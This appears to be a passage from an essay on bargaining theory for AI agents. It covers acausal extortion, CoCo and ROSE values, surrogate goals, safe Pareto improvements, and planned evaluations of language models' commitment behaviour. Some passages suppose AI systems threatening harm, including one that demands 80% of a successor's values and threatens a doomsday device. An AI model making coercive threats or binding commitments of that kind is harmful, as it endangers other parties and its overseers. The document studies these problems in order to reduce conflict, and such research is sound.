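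Finding the default by searching for proofs has a different weakness. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a method in which an agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I refuse, I get −10". This can produce what the essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* calls "spurious counterfactuals". A target might prove "if I refuse, I lose 1,000" and therefore pay, even though nobody threatened it. The statement is true in classical logic because the target never refuses, and a conditional with a false premise is always true.

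*Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, by Kocurek, gives the most useful current account for this purpose. Kocurek favours causal decision theory, but argues that the problem is smaller than both supporters and critics of functional decision theory have assumed. Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 7. We can't sensibly ask what would have happened if 7 had been even, but we can ask what would have happened if the winning number had been even, because a different number could have won. Similarly, a given function can't have a different output, but an agent could have run a different function. An agent that is unsure which function it runs can ask what would happen if its function, whichever it is, returned "refuse". Schwarz had suggested a similar approach, and a participant in the discussion of *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* also preferred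 to let an agent's source code vary with its policy, because this doesn't lead to contradictions.

The same move works when the target doesn't know the demander's exact program, because "if the demander's program, whichever it is, had made no demand" then describes a possible situation. But this helps least where acausal demands are most plausible. Kocurek notes that people rarely know their own decision procedures, while artificial agents may be able to read their source code. A target that can predict the demander reliably may also know its program, which would make the supposition impossible again.

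For such agents, Kocurek proposes that supposing the impossible means temporarily reinterpreting the words that describe it. To suppose that a program returns "no demand", the target treats the program's name as referring to something that does return it, and works out what else would then be true. He shows that an agent can reason like this without breaking the laws of probability, which Schwarz had worried about. Which reinterpretations are reasonable remains open. Kocurek says this depends on the context, and concedes that in a sense the problem lingers. For example, a second demander might run a slightly different version of the pressure demander's program. The target's default is 0 if the reinterpretation covers both versions, but lower if it covers only one, because the other demander still makes its demand.

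When an agent considers an action that it is certain not to take, ordinary conditional probability is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. In such cases, Meulemans and colleagues have their agents consult a "dependency distribution", a set of probabilities that specifies how the agents' policies are linked. An outside source supplies this distribution, and all the agents know it.

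A target in the paying pattern needs such a distribution because it is certain to pay but has to consider what would happen if it refused. Let r be the probability that the demander has acquired the taste for harm, given that the target refuses. Refusing gives the target an expected payoff of −10r and paying gives it −4, so refusing is better if r is below 0.4. If the target holds the demander's character fixed, r is 1 and it keeps paying. If it supposes that the demander would have foreseen the refusal and not acquired the taste, r is 0 and it refuses. Which pattern occurs therefore depends on how the target reasons about the impossible refusal, and neither logic nor the definition of extortion determines r.

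## What can agents do if they cannot agree on a default?

Agents that derive different defaults might avoid the dispute by settling who is entitled to what, or by using a bargaining rule that makes threats worthless. If neither works, they could accept the disagreement and try to make it less destructive.

### Who is entitled to what?

One reply to Armstrong's game tree suggested that "property rights" might be a better name for defaults. If a couple has the right to keep their affair out of other people's pictures, a photographer who charges them to suppress a picture of it is selling back something they already own. But if photographers may publish whatever they see in the street, the same fee compensates the photographer for giving up the right to publish it.

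The person who suggested this wanted to assign rights so that nobody has to negotiate later to correct a bad assignment, since negotiating is costly and sometimes impossible. The best assignment is then the one that negotiation would have produced. By this standard, the Soviet Union had no right to put missiles in Cuba, because everyone could foresee that talks would end with their removal. Another participant doubted that anyone could foresee this, given the American missiles in Turkey, and added that people rely on markets because they often can't predict the outcome of a negotiation.

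In the three numerical cases, the process is worth at most 3 to the demander and costs the target 10, so free negotiation would end with the process off. A rule that copies this outcome gives the target a right to be free of the process. The target's default is then 0, and all three demands are extortion, even the own-use demander's. But the rule also applies to the payment, which costs the target 4 and is worth 6 to the demander. The demander would have the payment after a successful negotiation, so the rule, taken literally, entitles the demander to it. The target's default is then −4, and none of the demands is extortion. Avoiding this requires treating the target's resources as already its own while leaving the process open to assignment, which decides part of the question beforehand.

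Comparing 3 with 10 also requires a common scale. If we multiply all the demander's payoffs by 4, the demander behaves exactly as before, but the process is now worth 12 to it. That is more than the 10 the target loses, so the right to run the process goes to the demander. Neighbours can measure both sides in money, and a court can choose the measure if they disagree, but distant agents have no common currency or court.

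Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has argued that utility theory lacks the concept of a boundary, such as a cell membrane, a fence or a national border. The parties could look for boundaries that already exist and take as their default that neither crosses the other's, so nobody would have to assign one. This explains what is wrong with a robbery, in which the robber crosses the victim's boundary. But a distant demander runs its process in its own region, and nothing physical reaches the target. If boundaries are physical, the demander can run the process or not without crossing one, so they don't determine which is the default. If the target's boundary instead surrounds everything it cares about, the process crosses it. But both agents may care about the whole universe, and then each needs the other's permission for almost anything.

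One commenter imagined a series of boundaries. When a bargain would require crossing one, the encounter escalates towards conflict, and the parties try to bargain again behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. Rival countries can do this because each sees where the other stops, but two isolated predictors would have to agree on the whole series by reasoning alone.

### The CoCo value

A bargaining rule that calculated a fair division from the players' options would make a separate list of rights unnecessary. The CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive value, is one such rule. Let T and D be the target's and demander's payoffs. The rule uses two quantities:

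- V is the largest total, T + D, that the players can produce together.
- W is the value of a zero-sum game in which the demander tries to make D − T as large as possible and the target tries to make it as small as possible.

The demander then gets ½V + ½W and the target gets ½V − ½W. This assumes that the players' utilities are comparable and can be transferred one for one, for instance by paying each other money that both value equally. To apply these formulas to the numerical cases, suppose the demander wants a resource from the target, and that handing it over lowers the target's utility by 4 and raises the demander's by 6. Suppose also that the two can exchange money.

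In the pressure case, the largest total is 6 − 4 = 2. In the zero-sum game, running the process lowers the demander's payoff by 1 and the target's by 10. This widens the gap between their payoffs by 9, so the demander runs it. The target keeps its resource, because handing it over would widen the gap by another 10. W is therefore 9. The demander gets 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, and the target gets 1 − 4.5 = −3.5.

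If the process did not exist, W would be 0 and each agent would get 1. The target hands over the resource either way, but the demander pays 5 for it without the process and only 0.5 with it. The demander therefore gains 4.5 from the existence of the process, even though it never runs the process and would lose by running it.

The demander would get more if the process were more harmful. If the harm were 100 instead of 10, it would get 50.5. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, makes the general point in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that if you have an option you don't care about, and the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the CoCo value lets you demand $500. Agents that adopt the CoCo value have an incentive to invent horrible weapons, which they never have to use. The fallback is essentially Nash's threat point, followed by an even split.

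The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a list of attractive axioms, so anyone who rejects it has to give up one of them. Diffractor gives up the axiom that gaining an option never leaves a player with less. In the game of chicken, suppose one car came without a steering wheel, through no fault of its driver. A sensible opponent swerves, so that driver does well. If somebody installs a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask the driver to swerve some of the time, so the new option leaves the driver worse off.

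The same axiom allows threats to affect the CoCo value. The argument for this value starts with a demander that can take only its most threatening action. A target facing such a demander would gladly accept the CoCo division instead. By the axiom, restoring the demander's harmless options can't reduce its share. But a target that would pay someone who, through no choice of their own, could only act harmfully has no reason to pay just as much to someone who could choose a harmless action.

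### Kinder fallback points

Under the CoCo value, the demander in the pressure case falls back on running the process at a loss, which it would regret if talks failed. Diffractor's alternative starts from a fallback that neither player would want to depart from if talks failed, and splits the gains from agreement evenly. In the pressure case, the players fall back on (0, 0) and end up with 1 each, as if the process did not exist. In the own-use case, they fall back on (−10, 3). Agreement raises the total from −7 to 2, so each gains 4.5 and they end up at (−5.5, 7.5).

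The fallback could be a Nash equilibrium, but Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended action based on a shared random signal and neither gains by deviating from it. The siblings who both want to leave for Olympos could toss a coin to decide who goes. The one who leaves gets 15 and the one who stays gets 10, so each expects 12.5, and neither gains by ignoring the result. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

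However, there are usually many such equilibria. The siblings would also be in equilibrium if they used a coin that favours one of them nine times in ten. Diffractor admits having no principled way to say that one equilibrium is fairer than another. Distant agents also can't watch the same coin. They could both use the digits of π as a source of chance, but they would still have to choose the same digits and interpret them the same way.

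A reader objected that the proposal ignores threats because running the process looks irrational once talks have failed, a reason only some agents would accept. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance might include the threat because of its effect on the talks. The same reader noticed that kinder fallbacks give agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. If the pressure demander acquires a use or a taste for the process, its share rises from 1 to 7.5 under the kinder rule, but only from 5.5 to 7.5 under the CoCo value, which already rewarded most of the threat.

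The reader suggested taking the disagreement point from what happens when bargaining fails. People who reach agreement never find out what their conflict would have been like, so the reader proposed assuming that some negotiations fail and learning from those. Distant agents, however, can't observe any failures to learn from.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed another replacement for the CoCo value, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It is based on how much a player could gain by acting first against an opponent that then does whatever suits it best.

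Suppose the demander acts first. Left alone, the target would choose its own favourite reply. The demander can instead pay it just enough to choose the reply that gives the largest total, and keep the rest. The most the demander can extract in this way is

S_D = max over the demander's actions of [max (T + D) − max T],

where both inner maxima are over the target's replies. S_T, the most that the target can extract by acting first, is the same with the roles reversed. If the demander acts first, it gets S_D and the target gets the rest of V. If the target acts first, it gets S_T and the demander gets the rest. Averaging the two orders gives the ROSE values:

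- The target gets ½V + ½(S_T − S_D).
- The demander gets ½V + ½(S_D − S_T).

In the pressure case, suppose the demander acts first and leaves the process off. The total is 2 if the target hands over the resource, and the target could get 0 by keeping it, so the demander can extract 2. If the demander runs the process, the total is at best −9 and the target could get −10 by itself, so the demander can extract only 1. S_D is therefore 2. A target that acts first does best by keeping its resource and extracts nothing. The result is (0, 2), the same as it would be without the process.

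In the own-use case, the demander can extract 5 by running the process first. A target that acts first gets −3, because it has to compensate the demander for the 3 that the process would earn the demander. The result is (−3, 5), with the target's share first, as in the table.

| Case | CoCo value | Kinder fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No process | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Pressure | (−3.5, 5.5) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
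| Own-use | (−5.5, 7.5) | (−5.5, 7.5) | (−3, 5) |
| Spite | (−5.5, 7.5) | (−5.5, 7.5) | (−3, 5) |

Diffractor proved that nobody's ROSE value changes if every player gets buttons that destroy other players' utility, up to any finite limit. Pressing a button doesn't reduce the player's own utility, and a player can combine it with any other action. If the demander destroys h units of the target's utility, the total utility falls by h, but so does the amount the target could get by rejecting the demander's offer. The difference between the two stays the same, so the demander can't extract any more. Under the CoCo value, the demander would gain h/2 from having the button.

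The ROSE value keeps the axiom that more options never hurt only for whichever player acts first. If one player can only pay and the other can only act, Diffractor shows that there is no other threat-resistant rule satisfying a few basic conditions. Take the own-use demander without the resource. It can leave the process off, giving (0, 0), or run it, giving (−10, 3). The ROSE value is (−3, 3), so the target pays 3 to have the process shut down. The proof reaches this result in four steps:

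1. Imagine that the demander can't run the process but has a button that gives the players (−3, 3). It can guarantee itself 3, it can't push the target below −3, and the total can't exceed 0. Only (−3, 3) gives both players what they can guarantee.
2. Let the demander destroy utility at no cost. A threat-resistant rule gives the same result.
3. Let it run the process. This adds nothing new, because it could already press the button and destroy 7 of the target's utility, which also gives (−10, 3).
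4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. The demander has fewer options, so it gets at most 3, but it can still guarantee 3 by running the process. The target gets the rest of the largest total, which is −3.

Diffractor has no equally satisfying proof for games in which both players can act. Treating each coalition as one large player, the obvious way to extend the rule to more than two players, fails in an example about a shared house. One of the players is a bomb, which loses 1 if it doesn't explode, though a dollar would be enough to stop it from exploding. It can get 0 by exploding, but the extended rule gives it only slightly more than −1, so it explodes. Averaging over every order in which the individual players might act solves this problem and guarantees each player at least what it could get alone.

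### Conditional threats and cheap bread

The buttons in Diffractor's theorem hurt the target whatever the target does. A demander that runs its process only if it predicts that the target will refuse is making a conditional threat, and Diffractor admits that the ROSE value still rewards such threats.

Suppose the pressure demander gains a third action, a switch that runs the process only if the target keeps its resource. If the demander acts first and sets the switch, the target's best reply is to hand over the resource and get −4. The total is 2, so the demander can extract 2 − (−4) = 6. The ROSE value moves from (0, 2) to (−2, 4), a gain of 2 for the demander. If the process did 100 of harm instead of 10, the result would be the same, because the target would still hand over the resource. The demander's gain from a conditional threat therefore depends on what it wants, not on how much harm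 it can do. In this respect the ROSE value is much better than the CoCo value, but this helps an acausal target little, since every acausal demand is conditional.

A reviewer of the proposal pointed out that a conditional threat is hard to distinguish from a conditional bonus. A player who offers money for the resource and a player who threatens harm if the target keeps it both make their behaviour depend on the target's choice. The rule would have to tell trade from extortion to reward the offer and ignore the threat, but it was meant to make that distinction unnecessary. Someone later reported finding a different rule that provably ignores conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

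Ignoring all conditional harm may not even be desirable. Another commenter imagined a homeowner who would defend their gold if a burglar tried to steal it. This is a conditional threat against the burglar, and it would be strange to want burglars to ignore it.

One objection to the ROSE value concerns Bob, a baker who has already baked a loaf and will throw it away if Alice doesn't take it. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays him one cent. If she orders before he bakes and the ingredients cost $1, she pays $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want the bread, she could pay $2.02 when she does, which averages the same. Bob covers his costs but makes no profit beyond the cent. The numerical cases have the same feature. When there is no process, the target supplies something worth 6 that costs it 4, and the demander keeps the whole gain of 2.

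If the two agents must instead agree on terms before anything can happen, the ROSE value splits the gains evenly, so a seller who values a chicken at $2 sells it for $5 to a buyer who values it at $8. If the seller can hand over the chicken without first agreeing on terms, the price is $2.01. Choosing between these descriptions means deciding who needs whose consent, which is a question about entitlements.

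The ROSE value also contains its own default, because the formula subtracts what the other player would get by doing whatever suited it best. This is close to the non-responsive baseline. Agents that all use the rule don't have to agree on a separate default, but they must agree on the rule. If they can't transfer utility, there may also be several ROSE outcomes. Diffractor suggests bargaining over which one to choose, and repeating this if several remain, because each round should leave less to argue about. One reader doubted that this would work against a player stubborn enough to risk everything over the small difference that remains. An agent might also lie about its utilities, as in Armstrong's examples.

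Agents with different ideas of fairness can at least avoid rewarding greed by using a method Yudkowsky proposed. Suppose Alice thinks she should get $60 of a shared $100 and Bob thinks an even split is fair. If Bob accepts her offer with a probability slightly below 5/6, she expects slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by asking for more than he considers fair. But they lose the whole $100 about one time in six.

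### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can also leave the disagreement unresolved and use a safe Pareto improvement to make its consequences less harmful. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes nobody worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published the first formal model of the idea in 2022.

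The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, uses a general definition. Let p be the list of policies that the agents would have followed, and let P be the set of all the lists under consideration. A safe Pareto improvement is a transformation f such that, for every p in P and every agent i,

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p),

where uᵢ is that agent's payoff.

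Surrogate goals, such as Alice's aversion to platinum spheres of an exact size, are an example. Suppose the target refuses to give in to a share x of the pressure demander's threats, and the demander carries those out. Now suppose the demander could instead threaten a harmless act that lowers its own payoff by 0.9, and that the target is equally likely to give in to either threat.

| | Target's expected payoff | Demander's expected payoff |
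|---|---|---|
| Original threat | −4 − 6x | 6 − 7x |
| Surrogate threat | −4 + 4x | 6 − 6.9x |

If x is 0.2, the target's payoff rises from −5.2 to −3.2 and the demander's from 4.6 to 4.62. Both gain for any x above 0, and neither loses if x is 0. The two agents don't have to know x or agree on whether the demand is extortion. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it an advantage that an agent's designer doesn't have to assess the underlying bargaining position. They also point out that surrogate goals don't harm the other party, unlike a commitment never to give in to threats.

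The improvement helps only when the target refuses to pay. The target still pays whenever it would have paid before, so the pressure demander collects just as many payments. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees this as a strength, because an agent that lowered its demands would be easier to exploit, while one that raised them would make conflict more likely. But it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an agent to refuse extortion.

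Other safe Pareto improvements change what happens after demands clash. In one of the centre's examples, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each can add a clause saying that if their demands are incompatible, both will fight for control without doomsday devices. The clause takes effect only if the other system has a similar one. Neither changes its demand, and they still fight, but the outcome is better for both.

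A third method works for games like chicken, in which it is hard to tell how the players would have behaved. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies token games, in which the players commit to act in the real game according to the moves they announce, and then announce their moves. Suppose two countries each decide whether to press a claim or give way, and each would normally mobilise its army first, which lowers its payoff by 1. If they instead announce "press" or "give way" and act on the announcements without mobilising, each country's payoff is 1 higher in every outcome. The game otherwise has the same structure, so if they play it as they would have played the original, both gain 1 without anyone having to predict who would have given way.

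### How the default comes back

Safe Pareto improvements remove the need to agree on a default outcome, because the guarantee covers every list of policies in P. But the guarantee holds only if the agents' behaviour stays linked to what it would have been otherwise. In the example of the two countries, it fails if announcing moves makes the countries bolder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore assume that players treat games with the same structure in the same way, after removing actions that are always worse than some alternative. One kind of agreement they study also lets the players act on what they would have done by default, which requires knowing what that is.

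The gravest difficulty is that agents may demand more because they know that conflict will be milder, just as an insured driver may take less care. In the surrogate case, a demander that loses less from refused threats has more reason to make them. Its counterpart will accept the arrangement only if it can be confident that this hasn't happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two ways to make this precise:

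- **Participation independence:** the agent's demands are the same as if the other agent had not joined the arrangement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before choosing them, that the other agent would not join.

Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other wouldn't join. It satisfies the first condition and violates the second. Both conditions depend on what the agent would have demanded in circumstances that don't arise, so the agents still need a default, but for demands rather than outcomes. They need this default to check that nobody has become greedier, rather than to tell extortion from trade. The centre hasn't settled which condition agents should require.

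Oesterheld has also pointed out that even if f(p) is better than p for everyone, it doesn't follow that the agents should use f(p) instead of some third policy. A target might prefer never paying to paying under either the original threat or the surrogate one. To recommend the surrogate, one needs a reason to think that the target would otherwise have followed a policy in P.

There can also be several safe Pareto improvements, and agents might insist on different ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) addresses this for agents that submit programs that can read each other. Each program may propose replacements for an outcome that is bad for both agents. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demands. For example, if two agents each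 demand 60 of 100 units, an agent that accepted the other's demand would get 40, so each is sure of at least 40 instead of a war. If an agent offers the other no more than this fallback of 40, the other has no reason to refuse a deal in order to get the fallback.

The assumptions are demanding. The agents must commit independently of each other, expect no punishment for taking part, and be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Distant agents can't inspect each other's programs, so they would have to predict these responses. If the demander wrongly predicts that the target will take a surrogate threat seriously, it loses a payment it would have received for the original threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk also reports that one of the paper's algorithms invites exploitation by offering its fallback unconditionally, though it thinks this is easy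 to fix.

### Testing AI systems

The centre's research agenda, published in April 2026, is mostly about AI systems that might rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. Two systems could each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either has seen the other's commitment. They could promise to back down if their demands clash, but each might fear that the other would exploit the promise. Developers could also cause the problem through seemingly prudent rules. For example, an AI that must never change its values without human approval could not adopt a surrogate goal if nobody was left to approve one.

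The centre plans to test whether current models make or recommend commitments that would block such improvements, including commitments that a user requests. It will also test whether they suggest an improvement when one is clearly advisable, understand the definition, reason correctly about the other party's incentives, and look for relevant information before making commitments. The tests will start with conversations, then use negotiations between language-model agents, and later more realistic simulations. The centre concedes that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and that evidence from current models may not apply to later ones.

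Results are still preliminary. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a benchmark under construction and a brief report on its first tests of commitments, and says that limited staff capacity is holding the work back. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure for further tests and gives his rough sense of which failures are unambiguous. The agenda reports only an informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

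*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) moves further from a fixed default. It doesn't assume that agents reach an equilibrium or share a bargaining rule. Each agent announces both its demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, so the agents choose the disagreement outcome. Before bargaining starts, an agent can also close the channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments. If Bob would commit to a high demand only because he expects it to influence Alice, she can remove his reason by making sure that she won't hear about it and so, for a while, can't respond to it. But Bob can close his channel too, and each may then commit to a demand that the other will never accept.
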